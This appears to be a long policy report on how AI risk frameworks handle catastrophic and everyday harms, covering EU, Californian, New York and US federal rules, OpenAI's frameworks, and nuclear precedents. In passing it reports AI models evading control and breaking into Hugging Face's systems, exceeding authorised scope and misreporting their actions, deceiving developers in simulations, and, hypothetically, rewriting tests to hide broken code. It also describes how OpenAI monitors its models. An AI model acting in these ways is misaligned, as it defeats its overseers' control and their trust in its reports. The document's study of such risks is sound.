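The chairs' first reason was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse.

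Second, the drafters thought that the makers of finished products, or other laws, could deal with these harms better. They were partly right, since a bank knows how it uses a model to judge loan applications and the model's developer may not. But *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the gaps this leaves. Many products built on a general-purpose model fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Where a product is high-risk, its maker only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. A bias that the model picked up in training may not be one of them. The Digital Services Act, another of the laws the drafters relied on, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly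 users in the EU.

Under the third draft, the developer could leave discrimination to the product's maker, who might have neither the legal duty nor the technical access to deal with it. The risk could then go unassessed, as with the hospital and its supplier.

The drafters' third reason was legal. They read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to mean that a systemic risk must arise from what the most advanced models can do and weaker ones can't. Older and simpler programs discriminate too, so on this reading discrimination doesn't qualify. CDT answers that an advanced model spreads a familiar harm much further, because so many products depend on it. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against it, so discrimination can grow with capability.

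The people who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the EU Council rejected the narrow reading in a joint letter to the Commission on 25 March. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, also objected, warning that the text was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

Some critics faulted the list for leaving out present harms, while Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, objected to the distant ones it included. In *EU AI Act*, the company complained that the compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It preferred to let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

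The change weakened the requirements for risks that became optional, such as discrimination. Under the third draft, a company had to define levels of severity for each compulsory risk, including one it would treat as unacceptable, and obtain an outside assessment before putting the model on the market. It had to do this for an optional risk only if it chose to select that risk, and the outside assessors did not have to ask what the company had left out.

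### Did fear of catastrophe cause the change?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) see the code as one sign of how far talk of AI catastrophe has shaped policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also note that the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe, to chair one of the code's working groups.

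The drafting history fits this explanation only loosely. Bengio took up the post in October 2024, and the draft that appeared the next month listed discrimination beside loss of control. Something else must explain why discrimination later lost its place. The authors of the joint letter suspected that the chairs were under great pressure to shrink the code so that more companies would sign it. (Meta refused to sign anyway when the final text came out.)

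The companies' existing policies probably better explain which risks the code covers. These policies already dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, and some dealt with models that act on their own, so a code that asked for the same things would require little new work. Barrett and colleagues deferred misalignment in their proposals to NIST for a similar reason, because it did not fit organisations' existing risk procedures. In Brussels, the relevant procedures were those of advanced AI developers, and discrimination did not fit them. In both cases, drafters who wanted wide acceptance left out what their intended users were not already doing.

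The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, a company must list possible systemic risks, and that it must look for risks to fundamental rights when it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise distinguishes the four risks that companies must always assess from the others they are expected to identify. A company can therefore look for discrimination and go no further if it decides that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it must always assess loss of control, which is one of the four.

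Even for the four compulsory risks, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. If a risk exceeds the company's own limit, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risk until it is low enough. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the best available methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule the risk out. This makes it harder for a company to rely on a weak test, but does less to prevent it from setting its limit too high.

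### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
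- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third route includes loss of control in the statute without specifying why a model might escape, so someone who thinks advanced AI will naturally seek power and someone who expects only software faults can both apply it. It also doesn't require deaths on the scale debated in arguments about extinction. The threshold of 50 casualties is far below the million deaths that counted as catastrophic in MIT's survey of experts, so a sceptic about extinction has much less reason to dismiss the risk.

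But escape alone isn't a catastrophe under this definition. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's computers during testing. A breach like that is good evidence that a model can evade control, but it falls far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A company still has to judge whether a small escape makes a large one foreseeable.

The law leaves the company most of the other judgements too. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk and reduces that risk. The state doesn't set the thresholds or approve the model. A developer that breaks its own rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders a definite promise to hold the company to, but also gives its lawyers a reason to word that promise loosely.

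OpenAI now has two main safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, sets out how the company meets the baseline requirements of the Californian and European rules. The older *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own approach, which may go further than the law. The two define severe harm very differently:

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
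| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 version | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A lawyer and a safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore both say "severe harm" and mean events that differ a hundredfold in scale. The legal document also mentions only deaths, while the statute includes serious injuries. OpenAI gives its figures as examples, so it has not necessarily excluded injuries, but an employee who read only that document might not realise that an accident that seriously injured 60 people would count.

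New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

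Like NIST's sentence about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present, the ban depended on a judgement that people could dispute. But a state official could have challenged the company's judgement, and a court could have enforced the ban. Only a duty to have a policy and report accidents remains.

### Who would have to prove the danger?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is yet law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable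 when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

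The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. If a developer needs approval to release a model, uncertainty can keep it off the market, but if the government has to convince a court to block the model, uncertainty allows its release. This difference could decide nearly every case involving loss of control. If Britain's AI Security Institute is right that no known method ensures alignment, a developer could not prove that its model was aligned, and a government would find it just as hard to prove that the same model was about to cause a disaster.

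"Imminent" would probably cause the government the most trouble. A model that can help design a pathogen may be dangerous for years before anybody tries to use it that way, and nobody can say when a model that hides its aims will act on them. Supporters of a high standard of proof can reply that officials who can easily block models might do so for political reasons, or might block so many that the public loses useful products for little gain in safety. A legislator could agree with both sides about how dangerous AI is and still have to choose whether to risk leaving a dangerous model available or blocking models without good reason.

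### How exact are a company's own thresholds?

For now, developers write most of the detailed thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks as the European code, but it defines some much more precisely than others. It sorts three of them into tiers, with the third tier being the most dangerous.

| Risk | What a model can do at the top tier | Status of the tiers |
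|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | OpenAI uses them for decisions |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or take a regulated or new biological threat through its full engineering cycle without human help | OpenAI has set them |
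| Loss of control | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods, and evade control without monitors reliably noticing | "Exploratory", except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | "Exploratory" |

OpenAI's second tier for biological weapons shows how exact a threshold can be. A model reaches it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, each gain might look small, even if ten of them together took a novice most of the way to making a weapon.

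OpenAI gives no such detail about nuclear weapons. It says it can't fully study them outside a classified setting, and that they also require fissile material and equipment that are very hard to get.

Naming a risk can achieve little, as manipulation shows. The European code lists it among the four risks that companies must always assess, and OpenAI gives it a heading. But OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it, and believes that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. The code's drafters used much the same argument, that the harm arises in use, to make assessing discrimination optional. Of the six steps at which a risk can be lost, manipulation passed the first, the scope of the text, but did not get past the choice of tolerance.

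The definition of loss of control is further along, because OpenAI has described what a dangerous model could do. At the second tier, for example, it could reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test, including monitoring of the reasoning it writes out before answering. But these criteria measure ability, and misalignment is about what a model tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its monitors but never try, or try constantly and get caught. For this reason, the second draft of the European code listed capabilities and "propensities" separately, and put misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in goals among the propensities.

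The top tier has another difficulty, because a model that can evade every test could also hide that ability. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is much stricter than waiting for proof, but OpenAI still decides what counts as ruling it out.

Independent raters found weaknesses across the industry in 2025. In July, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies on how well they identified, analysed, treated and governed risk. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also published that month, graded companies on a wider range of conduct. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety planning. The institute campaigns on existential risk and might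 be expected to grade severely, but SaferAI also gave low scores using a different method. Both sets of scores predate most of the documents and decisions of 2026, so they are a poor guide to which company is ahead now.

### The model that nobody was monitoring

The Hugging Face break-in tested how well a developer with written thresholds monitors its own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

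OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps explain the gap. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which was its own staff's use of advanced models and the main training runs. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model could use tools. This was a reasonable use of a limited budget, but the danger came from work the company had judged less urgent. It had based its categories on an incorrect estimate of the model's abilities.

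OpenAI then adopted a more exact rule:

1. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is roughly every word or part of a word that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
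4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This decides in advance what happens when nobody knows whether something is wrong. An engineer who thinks loss of control is far-fetched and one who worries about it both have to pause the run unless they can show that nothing is wrong. This adds expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it watches, and the company interrupted one stage of training for two weeks while it improved its defences. Its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI would have had cheaper ways to respond if it regarded misalignment as a public relations problem.

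The rule came after the breach, though, and OpenAI admitted that it needed an approach beyond its existing *Preparedness Framework*. Most of that document dates from December 2023, according to Constantin. So a precise framework can also become outdated and miss a risk if it focuses on the dangers of earlier models.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at the company, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it reported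 what it had done.

These tests mostly isolate misalignment, since the model can exceed its instructions without anyone misusing it. If the model also gives a misleading account of its actions, it is harder to catch that it exceeded its instructions.

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 counts against the view that companies stop considering misalignment once they have to act. The company had a way to measure the risk and a senior person responsible for it, whose concern led the company to abandon the release at considerable cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, though some people will have suspected one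 because warnings about a product's power can also advertise it.

It is harder to say whether a written threshold produced the decision. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. None of these limits how often a model may deceive its users or exceed its instructions. The loss-of-control tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* come closer, but they describe what a model can do, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. In August the company had announced that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". The GPT-6.1 decision is consistent with that written requirement, but the announcement set no threshold for meeting it.

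On the day of the decision, OpenAI also published guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI may have had a definite internal limit that it did not publish. On the public evidence, though, people at OpenAI used their discretion to apply a standard that the company had announced in general terms but not yet turned into a rule.

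OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the highest published threshold. The written policy required stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI released Astra with them. By contrast, the later model that failed two alignment tests with no published threshold did not go on sale.

A company has a sensible reason to treat the two differently. It can put safeguards around a powerful but obedient model, for instance by blocking dangerous requests. If the model oversteps its instructions and hides this, the company can rely less on what the model does or reports, including its part in those safeguards. But a reader of the published thresholds could not have predicted that hidden disobedience would stop a release and that a model's power would not.

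Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests that the standard was at least partly relative. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last is simple and prevents a steady decline, but it depends on how good the last one was. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that same day that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it stated were real. Jackson cites the report as evidence that models already on sale carry risks too. OpenAI may not have known of this result when it released GPT-6 Astra, in which case a comparison with that model would have set a lower standard than the company intended.

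Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Competitors have strong reasons to release a model that OpenAI would hold back, and OpenAI's own leaders might decide differently next time. The *Preparedness Framework* allows them to, since they can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A published limit would at least have let outsiders see whether the leaders had kept to it.

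If OpenAI had set a strict limit in 2025, promising to stop only at the thresholds it could then define, its staff might have had less authority to stop a model for a fault that the document did not cover. Loose standards let an influential safety team act on a risk before anyone has agreed how to measure it, but a team with little influence can lose the argument without leaving a record. OpenAI has since begun to write this practice down. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes alignment testing among the steps for using a model inside the company.

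One shelved model can't show how often discretion works. The public learned about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. If another developer had judged similar results good enough and released its model, there might have been no announcement to report.

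## What do organisations do with general frameworks in practice?

Organisations that only buy or use AI rarely announce which risks made them hesitate, and NIST's framework does not require them to. Researchers have therefore simulated staff, interviewed the few people willing to talk, and collected documents that a law requires employers to publish. None of the researchers checked whether companies' risk registers listed catastrophic risk or misalignment. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a register would show much more directly than these sources whether a company had dropped a risk.

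### A simulated lender

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested whether simulated staff at a consumer lender could turn NIST's AI RMF into decisions that mattered. The language model GPT-5.5 played a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and a "system owner" who works closely with the AI system. In each trial, the model read the framework and dealt with one of three problems in one of two AI systems. One system scored loan applications for risk, and the other was a language model "copilot" that helped human underwriters.

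A language model scored 120 responses, five for each combination, against fixed criteria. Every response got full marks for understanding the role, turning NIST's guidance into suitable tasks, and working out who was responsible for what.

Scores were lower on whether those tasks would help the company as a whole notice a problem, decide what to do and correct it. All 30 of the senior executive's responses passed, as did 18 of the business-line executive's, but only six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Junior staff may be the first to see that something is wrong, but they often can't suspend the system or pay for a repair.

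Even fewer responses plausibly explained how the risk itself would fall. The table shows how many of the 20 responses in each group passed.

| Problem | Scoring model: better governance | Scoring model: lower risk | Copilot: better governance | Copilot: lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A borderline lending decision with a weak justification | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Apparent discrimination | 13 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
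| Staff relying too much on the system, or using it in unplanned ways | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The scoring model has thresholds and error rates that staff can check and adjust. Much of the copilot's risk comes from how underwriters use it, for instance if they stop questioning its suggestions. The simulated staff could describe this problem, but none of their 20 responses convincingly explained how to reduce it.

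Simons and Broniatowski say that their results describe a model's answers and don't predict how employees would behave. They think the simulated staff knew more than real staff would about who could decide what. The scoring also depended heavily on whether a response reached someone with authority, so the junior roles were always likely to score low.

None of the three problems was catastrophic, but they differed in how often they improved governance. Apparent discrimination led to better governance in 28 of 40 responses, more than twice as many as over-reliance did. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to familiar procedures, since everyone at a lender knows that discrimination can bring in lawyers and regulators. A system owner who suspected the copilot of hiding its mistakes would have no such procedure to follow. If real lenders resemble the simulated one, system owners are less likely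 to escalate misalignment than discrimination.

### Work that falls between teams

NIST's four functions do not match the way AI projects usually divide the work. Suppose one company builds a hiring model, another tests it, and a third protects it from hackers. The model turns out to mark down older applicants, even though the builder met the specification, the tester measured accuracy as agreed, and the security firm kept hackers out.

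Organisations' contracts may settle who pays for what, but not who should check the model for unfairness or who can decide that it is too unfair to use. Organisations could easily overlook misalignment in the same way, because a model that sometimes misreports what it has done might still meet its specification, pass an accuracy test and never cause a security breach.

The companies could sign a joint agreement that assigns every duty in the framework to someone, including duties that continue after the model is in use. They would then have to tell one another about faults, which is awkward for firms that compete or fear lawsuits. Because the framework is voluntary, no regulator is responsible for checking for duties that no company has taken on.

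### What practitioners worry about

The people responsible for a system's safety may not know that it contains AI. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, report a case they heard from a cybersecurity expert at a very large electronics company. A car's braking system had about 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning, but the safety engineers who had to sign off the brakes said there was no machine learning on the vehicle. They could have filled in any risk framework conscientiously and still left out the machine learning.

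The study consisted of about five hours of open-ended conversation with five people, including three employees of a medical device manufacturer and a policy expert who had worked for Britain's medical device regulator. Many of the researchers' other contacts would not go on the record, and the manufacturer insisted on approving what the researchers published.

The regulator had difficulty because the rules for classifying devices hardly mentioned automation. They did not clearly distinguish a system that recommends a treatment and waits for the doctor to start it from one that starts the treatment unless the doctor objects. When a device was new, the manufacturer sometimes assembled well-known experts to name a minimum accuracy, then tried to persuade the regulator that these were the right experts to ask.

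Customers also influenced how much risk the manufacturer accepted. Its engineers had designed an image classifier that could leave uncertain images to people. When it did this for the hardest 10% of images, it made almost no mistakes on the rest. Some customers disliked having to check one image in ten, so the company had to discuss accepting more errors in return for less checking. NIST would call the outcome a risk tolerance, but it depended partly on how much work customers were willing to do.

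The cybersecurity expert raised the study's only society-wide danger. An attacker could disrupt a car's sensors so that it could no longer detect the state of its brakes, and the car would stop as a precaution. Stopping is sensible for one car, but the expert asked what would happen if 40 million vehicles did it within an hour, and admitted to having no idea how an engineer could give an answer that would hold up in court. The danger involves no misalignment, and anyone who assessed cars one at a time would miss it.

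The manufacturer had adopted some safeguards for other reasons that might also help with misalignment. A separate electronic board, which software could not access, could shut off a device's laser. The company also froze its machine-learning models before regulators approved them, because nobody could check what a model learned afterwards. An organisation can therefore reduce a risk that it has not listed in its register, so even a complete set of registers would not show how well protected companies are.

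Crabtree and colleagues write that, as far as they know, general frameworks contain none of the risks they identified. That seems too strong, since NIST's framework covers third-party software and risks that are hard to measure. But the safety engineers would not have learned what was inside their brakes from a general reminder about suppliers. Crabtree and colleagues argue that such problems come from the way organisations work and must therefore occur elsewhere. This is plausible, but evidence from five people can't show how often they occur.

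### Negotiating what a rule means

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops an AI system under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on what the law requires. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) treats both the system and the legal requirements as boundary objects. For example, the engineers at a recruitment start-up see "human oversight" as something to build, while the regulator sees it as an obligation to enforce.

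People can share the phrase "sufficient human oversight" without noticing that they mean different things by it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore recommend "boundary negotiating artifacts", which are documents, models or procedures that one group uses to explain its view to another. The museum in Berkeley needed them less because its objects already had a structure everyone could recognise, such as the features of a bird, whereas people have to work out a structure for "sufficient human oversight".

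A draft test plan could reveal disagreements that a general framework leaves unstated. Suppose a start-up writes that a recruiter can overrule its software's ranking of applicants. A regulator asks how many rankings the recruiter has to check in an hour, and the start-up admits that it is 300. They can now argue about whether 12 seconds per applicant counts as oversight. Before that, both could support oversight without having to say what they thought it required.

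Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is useful, because regulators who fix a rule's meaning too early stop learning from the companies that try to apply it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no fieldwork of its own, but it cites a workshop on the Act's human oversight rules. Participants there found the vague requirements a problem but liked being free to bring in several points of view. Leaving rules open while regulators learn suits recruitment software better than a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

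In a sandbox, unlike under NIST's framework, somebody outside the company sees how it has interpreted the common text. The company and the regulator write an exit report that other regulators can learn from. The EU's AI Office is responsible for a separate sandbox for general-purpose AI, which would be the more natural place to negotiate what "loss of control" means.

In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe software they built for sandboxes. It has a catalogue of tests, a dashboard where engineers and regulators can comment on the results, a log that users can't secretly alter, and an automatic report. People with different expertise need to discuss what a score means, because an object detector that is right 99% of the time might be fine for a security camera but dangerous in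 a driverless car.

The designers showed three successive versions at conferences and a workshop, to audiences of ten to about a hundred people. Only technical users really understood the original concept. The next version still concentrated on technical testing, so the designers added a form for describing the system and checklists for cases that need lighter checks. Audiences liked the final version, but the designers gathered these reactions informally and left a proper evaluation for later. Like NIST's generative AI profile, a catalogue of tests may favour risks that are easy to test. Checklists could cover other risks, but only if someone writes questions about them.

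### When employers decide whether a law applies

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, shows what can happen when an organisation does not have to explain to anyone how it interprets a rule. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may use an automated tool for employment decisions only if they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

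The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. This means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might apply to only one of two employers who buy identical software, because they describe their hiring decisions differently. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers fall outside the law if they ensure that human managers play the predominant role.

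*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the law's first few months. A team of 155 students, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or were exempt from it, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that it did not apply. It might also have carried out an audit and kept the result private to avoid trouble.

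Almost all the published audits reported a ratio above 0.8, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for American discrimination cases. If half the men who apply get through, at least 40% of the women should. These results may not be typical of hiring software, because employers with worse figures had good reason not to publish them. The law does not ban biased tools, but a bad audit could help somebody sue under another law. The maximum fine for one continuing violation was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

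Metaxa and colleagues (2025) had found 116 public audits by early November 2024, after considerable trouble locating them. This figure can't be turned into a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Later evidence shows that enforcement was a problem as well as the wording. New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the auditors also rechecked 32 companies where the city had found hardly any violations, and identified 17 potential violations. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

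So a determined inspector could find possible violations under the law's existing definitions. But those definitions made it much harder for job applicants and researchers to do the same. The city has a similar difficulty with its own AI because it relies on its agencies to report what they use, as City & State (2026) noted in its coverage of another state audit.

A simple amendment would help. It could require employers to record why they decided the law does not apply to them. If an employer wrote that managers read every application, an inspector could ask the managers whether they do. A general framework could similarly require a bank to record why it left loss of control out of its assessment.

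### Should an ordinary company assess catastrophic risk?

In many cases the bank or a hospital could reasonably leave loss of control to the model's developer. So could a restaurant chain that uses AI to schedule shifts. If ten thousand such companies each wrote a paragraph about human extinction, the world would be no safer, and they would have less time to check whether the software gives the same people the worst shifts every week.

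Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) support this division of labour in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*. They point out that a developer knows more about how an AI system works and was trained, while the company using it knows more about its inputs and outputs. Most of the group work at Google, which both develops and uses AI, and they draw on professional experience rather than a study of outcomes. But it is hard to dispute that developers and the companies using their systems see different parts of the risk.

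An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also recommends that companies using AI assess the harms of their particular uses, not the full range of possible risks. But it warns that developers assessing catastrophic risk by themselves often amounts to self-regulation, and it calls for governments to require or encourage companies to bring in outside experts.

An organisation that uses an AI system has less excuse for ignoring catastrophic risk if it gives the system control over something large. The operator of an electricity grid may know little about how a model was trained, but it decides whether the model can disconnect a city. A carmaker decides whether millions of vehicles will respond to the same fault in the same way. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, whoever has the relevant information or power should assess a risk, so the grid operator and the carmaker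 would each do part of the assessment.

Ordinary users may also see warning signs before anyone else. If a coding assistant rewrites tests to hide a broken program, the software company using it may notice long before the assistant's developer does. The company can report this without a theory of misalignment, but it has to know where to send the report.

For most companies, a short entry in the risk register would be enough. It could state who is assessing the risk of loss of control, what evidence they have provided, and which incidents the company will report to them. An auditor could then distinguish a company that relies on its supplier to address the risk from one that has never considered it.

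A survey of risk registers would also have to distinguish between companies by how much control they have over critical systems. A finding that 95% of companies never mention catastrophe would mean little if most of them were restaurants. Researchers would learn more by asking each company who it thinks is responsible for catastrophic risk, and then asking its supplier whether it agrees.

### Everyday harms get lost too

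The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is mainly about harms that are not speculative. It argues that companies and governments have come to treat risk management as a series of technical checks on AI models, which they can pass without making people any safer. The essay does not fault the wording of NIST's framework, which it praises for looking beyond the technology to the people and institutions around it. It criticises later work at NIST and the AI safety institutes for concentrating on models.

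After the levees around New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a chatbot company might filter each answer for dangerous content but miss harm that builds up over a very long conversation, in which safety training can become less effective.

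The essay proposes starting with a harm and working backwards to everything that contributes to it. In the case of sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, suppliers of training data can remove such images, search engines can stop listing them, payment companies can refuse to deal with sites that sell them, and victims' organisations can help identify them. The essay argues convincingly that the developer of an image generator could not take all these steps alone, but it does not measure how much the combined effort reduced the abuse.

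If organisations overlook everyday harms too, doubts about distant dangers can't fully explain why they leave out catastrophic risk. In New York, discrimination had its own law, a numerical test and living victims, yet most employers in the student study published nothing. Costs, weak enforcement and the freedom to decide what counts can stop organisations from acting on a risk that almost everyone accepts is real. But there are more chances to correct everyday harms, because a rejected applicant can complain and the state's auditors could recheck 32 companies.

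It is easiest to work backwards from a harm that has already happened, but a company can also work backwards from one that has not. The carmaker could imagine 40 million vehicles stopped and ask what would have to go wrong for that to happen. It might then decide to let drivers override the precaution, or to vary the sensors so that one trick could not fool every car. Its engineers could do this without agreeing on how likely such an attack is.

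## How have shared standards in other fields treated rare disasters?

Nuclear regulators, banks and industrial companies have used shared risk standards for decades. Regulators and researchers have examined how some of those standards treated the rarest and worst events. Their accounts show where risk assessments left out disasters, what led assessors to include them again, and how much vague wording contributed to the omissions.

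### The accidents that nobody had to discuss

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major decision, such as licensing a nuclear power plant, before carrying it out. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, proposed standard assumptions about accidents for use in these descriptions. It sorted accidents into nine classes, from trivial to very serious, and told applicants to assess the consequences of Classes 2 to 8, but not those of Class 1, which were too trivial to matter.

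Class 8 contained the "design-basis accidents", the worst accidents that a plant's safety systems had to handle. (Regulators had earlier used the term "maximum credible accident" for much the same idea.) Class 9 covered anything worse, where a series of failures went beyond what the designers had provided for. The AEC acknowledged that the consequences could be severe, but it considered such accidents so improbable that the risk to the environment was extremely low. It concluded that it was "not necessary to discuss such events".

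The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later described what followed in a memorandum circulated by its secretary, *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1980). The nine classes gave utilities, regulators and other agencies a common way to describe accidents, and they made reviews quick. The NRC said a typical assessment consisted of a two-page summary of why the risks were low and a one-page table of estimated consequences that left out Class 9. The estimates changed little from plant to plant and covered only airborne radiation. Yet the environmental statement was usually the only licensing document that many people outside the NRC looked at, and someone living near a proposed reactor could read it without learning what a meltdown might do to their town.

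The AEC still worked to keep meltdowns improbable through multiple physical barriers, conservative design and constant inspection. But leaving the worst accidents out of the environmental statement mattered for decisions that depended on consequences, such as where to build. A reactor beside a city and one in a desert might be equally likely to melt down, but a meltdown near the city would endanger far more people.

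As soon as the AEC published its proposal, critics complained that it offered no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore, and that it discussed probabilities only in the most general terms. The AEC never made the proposal a final rule, and in 1974 it described the text as still under consideration. Even so, the AEC's staff and then the NRC's followed the proposal, with few exceptions, for more than eight years.

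During that time the evidence for leaving out Class 9 got weaker. The Reactor Safety Study, which the government published in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975, was the first detailed study of nuclear accident risk. It found that Class 9 accidents accounted for most of the risk. They were rarer than other accidents but could do far more damage, like the catastrophe compared earlier with a privacy leak.

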